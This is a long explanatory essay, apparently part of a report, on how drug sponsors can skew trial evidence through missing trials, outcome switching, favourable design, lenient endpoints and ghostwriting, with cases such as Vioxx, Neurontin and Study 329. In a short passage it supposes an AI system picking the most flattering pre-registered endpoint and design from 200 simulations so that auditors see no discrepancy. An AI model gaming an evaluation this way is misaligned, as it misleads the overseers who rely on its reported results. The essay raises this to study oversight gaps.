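Adda and colleagues found no cluster of results just past the significance threshold for any group of sponsors, although earlier researchers had found such clusters in academic journals. However, the number of phase III results from smaller companies, meaning all except the ten with the largest revenues, jumped suddenly at the threshold. The jump for the ten largest companies was small enough that it could have been chance. Trials by universities and public agencies showed no jump in phase II or phase III.

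The way a company records its results can look like gaming. Colgate Palmolive had entered a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, apparently meaning "0.05 or less". Adda and colleagues removed the company's trials, which would otherwise have created a misleading cluster of results at the threshold.

The share of companies' trial results that were statistically significant rose from 45.7% in phase II to 70.6% in phase III. For universities and public agencies, it was about 35% in both phases. Since the FDA relies mainly on phase III, the rise could mean that companies hide or improve results when the stakes are highest.

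### Dropping weak candidates between phases

Success rates can also rise from phase II to phase III without anyone hiding results. Phase III trials are expensive, so companies run them mainly for drugs that did well in phase II. Suppose 100 drugs finish phase II and 40 succeed, and the companies continue with 30 of the successes and 10 of the failures. If every drug then gets the same result as before, 30 of the 40 phase III trials succeed, and the success rate rises from 40% to 75%. Adda and colleagues call this selective continuation.

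To measure it, they read the phase II protocols, identified the main treatment in 1,773 trials, and searched the registry for later phase III trials of the same treatment for the same condition. From these matches, they estimated how much a good phase II result raises the chance that a company continues to phase III. They then weighted each phase II result by its chance of leading to a phase III trial, to calculate the success rate expected in phase III if companies did nothing except drop weak candidates.

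For the ten largest companies, the share of significant results rose by 21.9 percentage points between the phases, and selective continuation explained about 85% of the rise. The remaining 3.4 points could be due to chance. For smaller companies, the share rose by 25.8 points, and selective continuation explained only 29% of the rise, leaving 18.4 points unexplained. The contrast held when Adda and colleagues separated large from small companies in 56 different ways.

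Part of the contrast comes from how readily companies drop a drug after phase II. About 34% of the smaller companies' phase II results led to a phase III trial, compared with 25% at the largest companies. Large companies usually have other drugs to spend the money on. Smaller ones more often continued after a weak result, so one would expect their phase III trials to fail more often than the registry shows.

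The 18.4 points are not a direct measure of cheating, because the calculation assumes that a drug will do about as well in phase III as in a similar phase II trial. Phase III trials are larger, which makes a real effect easier to detect, but good phase II results are often partly luck, so the drugs tend to do worse the next time. These two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions and may not cancel out. Still, the smaller companies are also the ones with the clear step at the threshold, and other research that Adda and colleagues cite finds that smaller sponsors comply less well with the rules on reporting results. Unreported failures seem the most likely explanation for at least part of the gap.

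Staged approval is largely meant to produce selective continuation, which spares patients from trials of drugs that are unlikely to help them, leaves more money for better candidates, and raises the share of drugs in the last stage that work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates work, and phase II lets through 80% of the working drugs and 20% of the ineffective ones. Then 80 working drugs and 180 ineffective ones continue, and the share that work rises from 10% to about 31%.

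An early result becomes misleading when a reviewer counts it twice. An ineffective drug that passed phase II by luck still has only a one-in-forty chance of passing phase III, because that trial uses new patients. But passing phase II doesn't distinguish it from the other drugs, since all 260 did. A reviewer who starts by assuming that 31% of phase III drugs work has already accounted for the phase II results and should not count them again as further support. This matters more now that the FDA's draft guidance lets a sponsor support one highly persuasive trial with early-phase results.

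Selection also exaggerates the size of a benefit. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 hospital schedules, each of which would really shorten the average wait by five minutes. The pilots measure this gain with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of five minutes. If only schedules with a measured gain above five minutes continue, about 50 do, and their average measured gain is nine minutes. In the next stage, the average falls back to the true gain of five. A reviewer who averages the two stages instead of using only the second gets seven minutes, which is 40% too high.

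An AI system with thousands of possible schedules could be even choosier than a large drug company. A high success rate in its later trials would therefore not be suspicious, but it should reassure a reviewer only if they could also see the earlier trials.

### Endpoints that change after the trial begins

A sponsor that publishes every trial can still change what counts as success. In the blood-pressure trial described earlier, the sponsor might register blood pressure at three months as the primary endpoint, find no benefit, and then present blood pressure at six weeks as the main result. Researchers call this outcome switching and can often detect it, because registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov keep old versions of each entry.

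Florez, Abi Jaoude and colleagues (2023), in *Incidence of Primary End Point Changes Among Active Cancer Phase 3 Randomized Clinical Trials*, examined 755 cancer trials. In 145 (19%), the primary endpoint changed after the trial had started, and for 70% of those trials the change was not disclosed in the published article. Of the trials with a changed endpoint, 61% were positive, compared with 51% of the rest, and the association remained after the team adjusted for funding and recruitment.

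Researchers rescuing failed trials would produce this pattern, but some changes are legitimate. Another trial may show that a different endpoint is more informative, or recruitment may be too slow for the original one. If researchers make the change before anyone knows which patients received the drug, they can't be choosing the endpoint that makes the drug look best. The registry, which gives some idea of the timing, showed changes in 120 of the trials. In 63 of these, the change came after the trial had finished collecting its main data. Florez and colleagues acknowledge that some of those entries may be late corrections of clerical errors.

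Estimates of how often trials switch outcomes vary widely. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, cites a median of 31% across 27 studies. At the high end, *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* reports substantive changes in 51 of 54 trials. But that count includes changes to secondary endpoints, and the most common change was a clearer or more specific definition.

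Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, studied trials at German university medical centres. They counted a change as major if it added or dropped a primary endpoint, or swapped one with a secondary endpoint. In a random sample of 292 trials, 55% had some change to a primary endpoint and 23% had a major change. Only two of the 161 articles on trials with changes mentioned them. In 14% of the sample, the article matched the latest registry entry because the sponsor or investigators had already changed the entry, so checking only the latest version would not have revealed the change.

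Researchers can now use language models to check these histories in bulk. *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model* (Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare the first and last registry entries of 27,227 trials of FDA-regulated drugs. The model flagged changed primary endpoints in 48% of trials with industry funding and 33% of those without, and changes became less common over time. These figures are approximate because, on a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.88 at spotting added endpoints but only 0.67 at spotting modified ones, the most common kind of change.

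In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) got better results by having models pick out most parts of each endpoint, such as the measuring scale and any cutoff score, then compare them between versions. In 150 trials, their method found 97% of the changed endpoints, and 95% of those it flagged had changed. It cost at most $1.80 per trial. The human raters saw one model's answers while making their own judgements, which may have made the agreement look better than it was.

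Articles are harder to check than registry entries, because their endpoints may be scattered through the text. In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) skipped finding the endpoints and asked small open models only whether a planned endpoint and a reported one were the same. The best combination was right 90% of the time, but a program that always answered "different" would have been right 79% of the time. Larger models may well do better. *RegCheck* (2026) describes a tool that leaves the final judgement to people. The user chooses what to compare, and the tool displays the exact passages behind each answer.

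Even a perfect detector would show only that an endpoint had changed. Someone would still have to establish when it changed, what the sponsor knew by then and whether there was a good reason for the change.

### What these comparisons miss

All of these methods start from a list of trials, so they miss any trial that nobody registered or filed. The FDA's list contains the trials that a company intended to use in an application. Both antidepressant studies also covered only pre-approval trials of approved drugs, so they leave out abandoned drugs and any trials that companies ran after a drug went on sale.

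A registered plan can also be too vague for anyone to tell whether the sponsor followed it. Ying and colleagues assessed this in 75 trials and found that only 13% of the endpoints were completely defined at the start, compared with 75% in the latest version. If a sponsor registers "improvement in depression", it can wait for the data before choosing the questionnaire, the score that counts as improvement and the date of measurement, and the final entry will look like a more precise version of the first.

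A sponsor can still game a precise plan by using existing data to choose a favourable design before registering. For example, an AI system could use the past records of all forty hospitals to simulate its schedule with 200 combinations of endpoint, pilot site and length of follow-up. It could then register the most favourable combination, run the pilot exactly as planned and report every result. An auditor who compared the plan with the report would find no discrepancy. If the schedule works only by putting a nurse at the door, the system would register time to first contact with a nurse as its primary endpoint.

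## How trial design and funding relate to favourable results

Favourable design means choosing the comparator, doses, patients, endpoints or analysis to make a good result more likely, without falsifying data. A sponsor can do this and still follow its plan exactly. Most of these choices also have honest uses, so a reviewer can't simply forbid them.

### Choices that can favour a drug

A new drug that is no better than existing treatments may still beat a placebo, so a sponsor that expects a close result against a rival drug has a reason to test against a placebo instead. If it does test against a rival, it can give the rival drug at a poor dose. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) looked for such dosing in company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. Some trials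 capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, below its most effective dose of 20 mg. Others allowed up to 12 mg of risperidone, although studies from the mid-1990s had found that doses above 8 mg caused more side effects with no extra benefit. Risperidone's own manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some of its trials.

A low dose can hide a real difference between drugs. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* (Leucht and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 78 blinded trials. Across all doses, clozapine was not clearly better than risperidone. In the two trials with average clozapine doses above 400 mg a day, clozapine was better by 6.6 points on the standard symptom scale for schizophrenia, which runs from 30 to 210. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two trials had 335 patients in total and a wider analysis of doses found no overall effect.

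The choice of patients can also favour a newer drug. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when companies tested newer rivals against it, so some patients may already have taken it without success. Suppose two drugs each help half of all patients, and a patient's response to one doesn't predict the response to the other. If the older drug has already failed to help 40% of the patients in a trial, it will help only 30% of the group assigned to it, while the new drug will help 50% of its group. Heres and colleagues found that trial reports seldom mention whether researchers excluded such patients.

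Some trials begin with a run-in period, in which every patient takes the drug for a few weeks. Researchers then remove those who respond poorly or have bad side effects, and randomly assign the rest to the drug or a comparator. If 30 in every 100 patients can't tolerate the drug, the main trial will contain almost none of them, and the drug will look much safer than it is. A run-in on placebo removes people who improve without treatment, which lowers the response the drug must exceed.

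Similarly, enriched enrolment admits only patients likely to respond, such as those with a particular genetic marker. The result is sound if doctors later select patients by the same marker, but misleading if they prescribe the drug to everyone.

A short trial can miss harms that take months to appear, and it can end before a benefit fades. It can also put the comparison drug at a disadvantage. Doctors have to raise the dose of risperidone or clozapine gradually, which isn't necessary with olanzapine, so in a trial of a few weeks the drug that needs gradual dosing may have little time to work.

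A composite endpoint counts several kinds of event as one. In a hypothetical trial of a heart drug with 1,000 patients in each group, the endpoint is death, a heart attack or a hospital admission for chest pain, and no patient has more than one of these. In both groups 40 patients die and 60 have heart attacks, but 140 patients on the drug are admitted to hospital, compared with 200 on placebo. The sponsor can truthfully report that the drug cut "death, heart attack or hospital admission" by 20%, from 300 patients to 240, although it prevented no deaths or heart attacks. Composite endpoints are still useful because they let researchers study rare events with fewer patients.

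Stopping a trial as soon as the results look good gives a drug more chances to pass by luck, as in the earlier example of a company that checks its p-value after every patient. Even with five equally spaced checks, a useless drug's chance of passing rises from 2.5% to about 7%. Sponsors can prevent this by planning the checks in advance and setting a stricter threshold for each. Even then, trials that stop early tend to exaggerate the benefit, because they stop when the results happen to look good. They also collect less data on side effects.

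In some fields, almost all trials use surrogate endpoints. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) examined 192 trials that compared a statin, which lowers cholesterol, with another drug. All but three measured only surrogates, such as cholesterol levels, not heart attacks, strokes or deaths.

### How a useless drug can be "no worse" than a good one

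In a non-inferiority trial, a sponsor has to show only that its drug is not worse than an existing treatment by more than a set amount, called the margin. This is reasonable for a drug that is cheaper or safer than the existing one, but a lot depends on who sets the margin and how.

In two of the trials that Heres and colleagues examined, the margin let a drug pass with just over 60% of the comparator's effect, measured as the fall in patients' symptom scores during the trial. But patients on a placebo usually improve too, so part of that fall is not due to the drug.

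Suppose symptom scores fall by 20 points on the existing drug and 14 points on a placebo. A margin of 40% of the existing drug's 20-point fall is 8 points. A product with no effect would perform like the placebo, 6 points worse than the existing drug, and so would be within the margin.

The sponsor must still show with the usual confidence that the shortfall is less than 8 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial with 130 patients in each group gives a drug as good as the existing one a 90% chance of passing. It gives a null product a 12% chance, about five times the usual rate. With 600 patients in each group, the null product's chance rises to 41%, because its true shortfall is less than 8 points and a larger trial is more likely to show this. Adding patients therefore helps the null product here, although it normally protects the reviewer.

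A margin of 3 points, half of the existing drug's advantage over placebo, would keep out almost all drugs that have no effect. But the sponsor of a drug as good as the existing one would need about 930 patients in each group to have the same 90% chance of passing. A sponsor with a good drug therefore has a reason to ask for a wide margin too. The trial has no placebo group, so a reviewer has to use older trials to judge how much of the 20-point fall comes from the drug.

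### When the winner depends on who paid

Heres and colleagues tested whether trials tend to favour the sponsor's drug. They replaced the drug names in the abstracts of 30 company-funded antipsychotic trials with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B". Two doctors who did not know who had paid for each trial then judged which drug the abstract favoured. They chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company had funded them.

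This can't all be because companies back the better drug. If olanzapine is better than risperidone, it should also do better in trials funded by risperidone's manufacturer. But authors choose what to put in their abstracts. A letter to the journal, *Comparing Antipsychotic Efficacy*, describes a trial funded by olanzapine's manufacturer in which the two drugs did not differ on 21 of 25 measures of efficacy, yet the abstract emphasized a difference.

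The pattern nearly disappeared when researchers used the underlying numbers. Leucht and colleagues, from the same research group as Heres, decided in advance which outcome to take from each trial. Sponsorship then made no significant difference, except in comparisons of clozapine with risperidone, and leaving out company-funded trials did not change the ranking of the drugs. Two trials funded by aripiprazole's manufacturer found it less effective than olanzapine. A more recent analysis, *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs in schizophrenia biased?*, looked at how many patients stopped treatment for any reason and found no average advantage for the sponsor's drug. So the slant in these trials came largely from how authors presented the results, although Heres and colleagues also identified some doubtful designs.

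The broadest evidence is in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical research. They combined 75 papers, published up to early 2015, that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if half of the other studies reported this, about 64% of company-funded ones would. Company-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often.

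Reviewers of medical studies usually check how researchers randomized patients, whether they concealed the next patient's assignment, and how many patients they lost track of. Company-funded studies did as well as the others on these checks and better on blinding. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003), an older review, also found more results favouring the sponsor but no sign of poorer methods. The usual checks therefore don't explain why company-funded studies favour the sponsor more often, and they wouldn't detect that a trial gave the comparison drug at too low a dose.

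Comparing industry-funded trials with all others can hide the effect of sponsorship, because when a trial compares two companies' drugs, either company may be the funder. Bero and colleagues found no clear difference between company-funded statin trials and the rest. Among the company-funded trials, however, the odds of a result favouring the drug under test were about 20 times as high when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. This estimate is very imprecise (confidence interval 4 to 93), but even the lower bound is a large effect. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones*, a study of diabetes drugs, also found less favourable results when a competitor was the sponsor.

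This may be one reason some samples show no effect of industry funding. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* covered 195 drug studies published in 2013. According to IFLScience, positive results were more common when the lead researchers had financial ties to companies, but not when companies had funded the trial.

### Whether companies simply back better drugs

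The innocent explanation for the Cochrane result is that companies pay for trials of drugs they expect to work, while universities and governments test more doubtful ones. Nobody can assign funders to trials at random in practice, so the closest available check is to compare trials of the same two drugs under different funders. If companies succeed only because they pick good drugs, those drugs should do equally well when someone else pays.

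*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) made this comparison for antidepressants and antipsychotics, using 509 published double-blind trials. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials that compared it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of those trials, but in only one of three with other funding.

Another example is the antidepressant paroxetine. The table shows the average share of patients whose symptom scores fell by at least half.

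| Who funded the trials | Paroxetine | Placebo | Paroxetine's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine's manufacturer | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Others | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The manufacturer's involvement was associated with an extra advantage of 14 percentage points. Results for single pairs like this one are unreliable because some depend on very few trials, so Oostrom combined all the pairs. A drug's average advantage over the other treatment in its trial was 0.35 standard deviations, and its manufacturer's sponsorship added 0.17, about half of that. (She measured the spread between groups in different trials, so these figures aren't comparable with the effect sizes from FDA's files.) A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective in its trial.

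The favourable results have a partly innocent explanation, since companies tended to fund trials of more effective drugs. They also chose weaker comparison drugs, by about 0.13 standard deviations. Comparing trials of the same pair of drugs removes both effects, so the remaining 0.17 standard deviations must come from something else.

The effect was larger, at 0.25, among pairs where companies had funded every trial, as one would expect if each funder favours its own drug. For antipsychotics alone it was 0.09, which could have been chance, so the result doesn't conflict with Leucht and colleagues' findings. When Oostrom gave larger trials more weight, the effect fell to 0.10.

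Funding still wasn't assigned at random. Sponsored trials took place about four years earlier than other trials of the same pair, when a drug may have been benefiting from a run of lucky results. Adjusting for time since approval lowered the estimate only to 0.14, but unrecorded differences in patients or treatment could explain some of it.

### How much comes from design and how much from missing trials

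Oostrom tested whether sponsors had chosen the doses, trial lengths and patients that suited their own drugs. These and other recorded features explained about 4% of the sponsorship effect, with a confidence interval of −38% to 45%, so they may explain almost none of the effect or nearly half of it. The comparison also leaves out the choice of treatment a drug is tested against, because that is the same across the trials compared, and anything the articles didn't record, such as how closely doctors monitored patients. The 4% is therefore not an estimate of how much favourable design matters overall.

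Missing trials explained much more. Good results made publication more likely for sponsored drugs but had little effect for unsponsored ones. To estimate how many trials were missing, Oostrom counted 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. She had results for only 23% of them.

She also had results from 77 unpublished trials. Including them reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%, and counting each one four times, to stand for others like it, reduced the effect by about half. If her sample contained only a quarter of all the trials, and the rest resembled her unpublished ones, the reduction would be about 90%. These calculations are rough because nobody knows the results of the missing trials.

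If missing trials are the main cause, the effect should shrink when sponsors have to register trials in advance. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to require registration before the first patient enrolled. Sponsorship added about 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to then, and about 0.07 in later ones. Registered trials showed almost no sponsorship effect, although the difference from unregistered ones was less certain. Other rules and attitudes were changing too, including a 2007 American law on reporting results, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

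Oostrom calculates that without the sponsorship effect, two fewer of the 30 drugs she studied might have been approved. That estimate seems doubtful if most of the effect comes from unpublished trials, which mislead doctors more than they mislead the FDA's reviewers. Favourable design is more likely to mislead reviewers than non-publication is, because it affects the trials they see.

### Weak endpoints that regulators accept

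Regulators sometimes promise in advance to accept weaker evidence than they would want once the results were in. Xu, Lopomo and colleagues (2025) call this leniency in *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*. In their model, only the company knows what a confirmatory trial will cost, and it may drop a promising drug if the cost is high. The regulator can encourage it to continue by letting it sell to part of the market early, lowering the standard for final approval, or both. Leniency always increases the number of ineffective drugs approved, but it can be worthwhile when a useful trial would not otherwise happen.

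Surrogate endpoints are a common form of leniency, and the case for them is strong when they predict real benefits. They shorten trials, which gives companies more time to sell a drug before its patent expires. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an article from the Institute for Progress, an American policy organization, cites an estimate that each year cut from the wait before a drug can be sold raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

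A drug that stops tumours growing may not lengthen lives, even though people whose tumours stop growing usually live longer. The best test of a surrogate is to compare many trials and see whether drugs with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on survival. By that standard, the time before a cancer grows or spreads is a good surrogate in advanced colorectal cancer and a poor one in breast cancer. FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer based on this surrogate, then withdrew the approval after later trials found no effect on survival.

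Many surrogates have never had such a test. Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had published a combined analysis of trials linking the surrogate to patients' outcomes. Of the other 15, only three showed consistently strong links. FDA's programme for validating new surrogates is demanding and took more than ten years to accept bone density for trials of osteoporosis drugs. Older surrogates can stay in use because FDA accepted them before. Sponsors can therefore use a weak old surrogate more easily than a better new one.

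Confirmatory trials are supposed to correct such mistakes after accelerated approval. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 46 cancer indications (a drug's approved uses) with accelerated approval. Nine of them gained final approval without statistically significant evidence of benefit in the medical literature. The FDA may have had unpublished evidence, but patients and doctors could not check it. The Institute for Progress reports that cancer drugs usually stay on sale even when later trials fail to show that patients live longer. The FDA now requires companies to start the confirmatory trial before it grants accelerated approval. This requirement makes it harder to delay the trial, but it does not oblige the agency to act on a bad result.

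The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how a surrogate can win approval for a drug with poor evidence. It slowed patients' mental decline in only one of its two trials. In 2021 the FDA gave it accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The agency considered this reduction reasonably likely to predict a benefit, although several large trials of other drugs had already shown that removing amyloid did not reliably slow decline.

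Regulators normally use a surrogate because they can't yet measure the outcome that matters. Here FDA had two trials that measured it, with conflicting results. The agency could approve the drug based on the surrogate without resolving the conflict, and nobody had to conceal a failed trial.

Three of the FDA's outside advisers resigned in protest. At $56,000 a year per patient, the drug could have cost Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, tens of billions of dollars a year. Medicare restricted coverage, and the manufacturer, Biogen, later withdrew the drug. A congressional investigation criticized both the scientific reasoning and the approval process. The Institute for Progress calls the case unusually egregious, so it is a poor guide to how often this happens.

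### Why favourable design is harder to police than concealment

Unlike a hidden trial or a changed endpoint, a favourable trial design leaves no mismatch between two records. The reviewer has to argue that a different trial would have been fairer, and often nobody has run that trial.

The sponsor usually has a reasonable defence. Leucht and colleagues describe a trial by ziprasidone's manufacturer that gave the rival drug, amisulpride, at only 100 to 200 mg a day. That dose suits patients whose main symptoms are withdrawal and lack of emotion, but it is too low for those with hallucinations or delusions. Whether the trial was fair depends on how many of its patients also had hallucinations or delusions, and the report left out the results for them. Heres and colleagues called most of the problems they found subtle, and acknowledged that they couldn't prove any had changed a result.

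The reviewer may also have agreed to the design. Besides the usual meeting before phase III, FDA gives sponsors of promising drugs closer advice through its "breakthrough" programme. Xu and colleagues note that the agency can use the programme to guide the design and specify in advance what evidence it will accept. Early agreement lets a reviewer correct a bad plan before patients take part. But a reviewer who has approved a comparator or endpoint will find it hard to reject the drug later over that choice, and the company could fairly complain that it had followed the agreed design.

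Several small advantages can also add up. Suppose a product with no effect is tested in a trial with 200 patients in each group, and one defensible choice shifts the result in its favour by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter of what researchers usually call a small effect. The product's chance of passing rises from 2.5% to about 7%. With four such choices, it rises to about 52%. A reviewer who objected to one of them would be arguing about a difference so small that a trial would need more than 8,000 patients in each group to detect it reliably.

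## What court documents show about ghostwritten and withheld evidence

Someone who finds a trial missing from the medical journals can't tell whether the company withheld it or an editor rejected it. A trial that gives a rival drug at a low dose may be a trick or reflect an honest disagreement about treatment. Lawsuits can settle such questions because they bring out emails, drafts and plans that employees didn't expect outsiders to read.

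In an American lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. A patient who blames a drug for a heart attack can use discovery to obtain the manufacturer's emails about the drug's risks. Courts often keep such documents secret unless someone objects. More than 14,000 plaintiffs sued the drug company Wyeth over breast cancer they blamed on its hormone treatment Prempro. About 1,500 documents from the case, many about ghostwriting, became public only after the journal *PLoS Medicine* and *The New York Times* asked the court to release them, according to *The Haunting of Medical Journals*. Its author had been a paid expert witness in the litigation.

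### From publication plan to journal

In ghostwriting, a sponsor plans or writes work that is published under the names of apparently independent authors. *Ghost Management* (Sismondo, 2007) argues that the writing is often only part of what the sponsor controls. It uses the term "ghost management" for cases where a company or its agents control several steps in the research, analysis, writing and publication of an article that carries academics' names.

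The process starts with a publication plan, which drug companies mostly buy from specialist firms. One firm, the Medical Knowledge Group, described working out the "key messages" and the possible authors and journals before designing any articles. Another, Complete Healthcare Communications, showed potential customers how ten trials could yield at least 24 articles.

Professional writers then prepare a draft, often from the company's own analysis of the data. The company or its agent invites academics to be the authors. They may edit the draft, but some never see the full data. The company helps choose a journal, submits the article and tracks the editors' requests. After publication, sales representatives show the article to doctors, and researchers include it in evidence reviews.

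A lawsuit gave researchers a detailed view of this work for Pfizer's antidepressant sertraline (Zoloft). In January 1999 the firm Current Medical Directions was coordinating 85 manuscripts about the drug. Its list recorded when each manuscript had gone to a journal, which changes the editors wanted and when the next version was due. Some entries listed the authors as "TBD" (to be determined).

Most of the manuscripts appeared in journals between 1998 and 2000. Sismondo found 211 articles from those years with sertraline in the title and 479 with it as a keyword, so he estimated that the firm had managed between 18% and 40% of the literature on the drug. The true share was probably somewhat lower, since not all 85 manuscripts were published. David Healy and Dinah Cattell, who analysed the list, reported that the articles were uniformly positive and mentioned too few side effects. Other researchers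 cited these articles an average of 20.2 times each, compared with 7.7 for other articles about sertraline. They appeared in more prominent journals, which may explain part of the difference.

A good hired writer can make a busy research group's paper clearer, and hiring one is not in itself fraud. Sismondo points out that a sponsor may have more influence through the study's design or statistics than through the paper's wording.

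### Rofecoxib and the deaths that Merck counted twice

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug because a trial had shown a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes. Thousands of patients sued. Researchers who had consulted for the patients' lawyers later published what they found in Merck's files.

In *Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting in Publications Related to Rofecoxib* (2008), Joseph Ross, Kevin Hill and colleagues described how Merck used guest authors. Merck's employees or hired writers prepared manuscripts, and the company then recruited academics, who were often listed as first or second author. One draft still listed the lead author as "External author?". Almost all the published trial reports disclosed Merck's funding, but only half of the 72 review articles disclosed that Merck had sponsored the article or paid its author.

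Merck's ADVANTAGE trial officially compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, to see which was easier on the stomach. *The ADVANTAGE Seeding Trial* (Hill, Ross and colleagues, 2008) concludes that Merck's marketing department designed it as a seeding trial, which is meant to get doctors into the habit of prescribing a drug. The trial enrolled more than 5,000 patients through hundreds of doctors, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew about the marketing purpose.

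The published report of ADVANTAGE left out some patient deaths. Its first author, Jeffrey Lisse, later told *The New York Times* that Merck "designed the trial, paid for the trial, ran the trial", and that the company had written the first draft and sent it to him to edit.

That report misled the doctors who read it, but other documents concern what Merck told the FDA. Merck was testing rofecoxib in people who had Alzheimer's disease or early memory problems, hoping to slow their decline. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal examined the deaths in two of these trials in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive Impairment* (2008). In April 2001 Merck's staff had combined the trials and counted every death, whether or not the patient was still taking the pills. They found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 on placebo, nearly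 three times as many.

Merck did not send this analysis to the FDA at the time. The safety report it submitted in July used an "on-treatment" count, which leaves out people who die some time after they stop taking their pills. By that count, rofecoxib patients died about 1.7 times as often as placebo patients. If the drug had no effect on survival, a gap as large as the one in the unsent analysis would arise by chance about once in 1,000 times, and a gap as large as the one in the July report about seven times in 100.

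An on-treatment count is a defensible way to look for side effects because it avoids blaming a drug for what happens long after a patient stops taking it. But if the drug makes patients so ill that they stop taking it and die a month later, the count can miss those deaths. Merck had done both analyses and reported the one that looked better to the regulator, which is a specification search.

Rofecoxib was already on sale, so the deaths were relevant to its warnings and to whether it should stay on the market, not to its first approval. In December 2001, the FDA's reviewers questioned Merck about the safety data, though they had seen only the milder figures. Merck disputed the accusation that it had misled them. Still, of these cases, this is the clearest example of a sponsor giving a reviewer a weaker version of a result than the one it had.

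### Gabapentin and the changing list of patients

The FDA first approved gabapentin, sold as Neurontin, as an additional treatment for epilepsy. Its makers, Parke-Davis and later Pfizer, also wanted doctors to prescribe it for migraine, bipolar disorder and several kinds of pain. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other, "off-label" uses, but companies generally may not advertise those uses. Journal articles are valuable to companies because they are an exception. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* explains that FDA guidance lets a company hand out peer-reviewed articles about an off-label use if the articles are not false or misleading. No rule requires the company to publish the rest of its findings.

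According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, Parke-Davis hired two communication companies to produce a series of articles on off-label uses of one of its drugs, and they paid doctors to work with ghostwriters. Researchers later matched seven published articles to one of the companies. Four were favourable to the drug and three were neutral.

The insurer Kaiser, which had paid for many of the prescriptions, sued Pfizer and obtained the company's protocols and internal trial reports. *Differences in Reporting of Analyses in Internal Company Documents* (Vedula, Li and Dickersin, 2013) compared these with the published versions. Dickersin had first seen the documents as an expert for Kaiser's lawyers. The company had run 21 trials of the off-label uses, and eight had never been published.

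The result of the comparison depended on which patients were counted. The usual standard is an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps the groups comparable by counting all patients in the group to which they were randomly assigned. If patients who do badly on a drug quit and are left out of the analysis, the drug looks better than it is.

Vedula and colleagues found six definitions of "intention to treat" in the protocols and articles, and none matched the accepted one. In one pain trial, the protocol included all patients who had taken at least one dose, but the results section of the internal report included only those whose pain had also been measured at the start. In a bipolar disorder trial, the internal report listed 42 patients randomly assigned to treatment and the article listed 25, a difference nobody could explain.

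One migraine trial assigned 145 patients, but the article based its main result on 87. It counted only patients who kept to a steady dose of 2,400 mg a day in the second part of the trial, which excluded people who couldn't tolerate that dose. The outcome the article called primary was not in the internal report. The same was true of three other trials among the ten for which the team had both documents.

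Some of this may be carelessness, because the internal documents also contradicted one another. *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070* reviews several comparisons, including an earlier one by Vedula and other colleagues that found discrepancies that are harder to excuse. Of the 20 gabapentin trials it covered, 12 had published results, and in eight of those the primary outcome in the article differed from the one in the protocol.

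Doctors and insurers were the ones misled here. The FDA had not approved the drug for any of these uses, so no approval was based on the articles.

### Study 329 and the good parts of a failed trial

Study 329 compared the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, with an older antidepressant, imipramine, and a placebo in 275 depressed adolescents. The resulting paper, published in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*, concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective".

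The trial had two primary endpoints: the average fall in a depression score, and the share of patients whose score fell by at least half or ended below a set level. Paroxetine did not beat placebo on either. In *the lesson of Study 329*, 1boringoldman quotes a 2003 letter to the journal in which Jon Jureidini and Anne Tonkin pointed this out using the article's own figures.

Healy describes an internal document from SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline. By his account, company staff recognized that neither Study 329 nor a second trial showed that paroxetine worked in young people, and planned for commercial reasons to publish the good parts of Study 329. He also says FDA files show that the company told the agency the trial was negative, and that the agency agreed.

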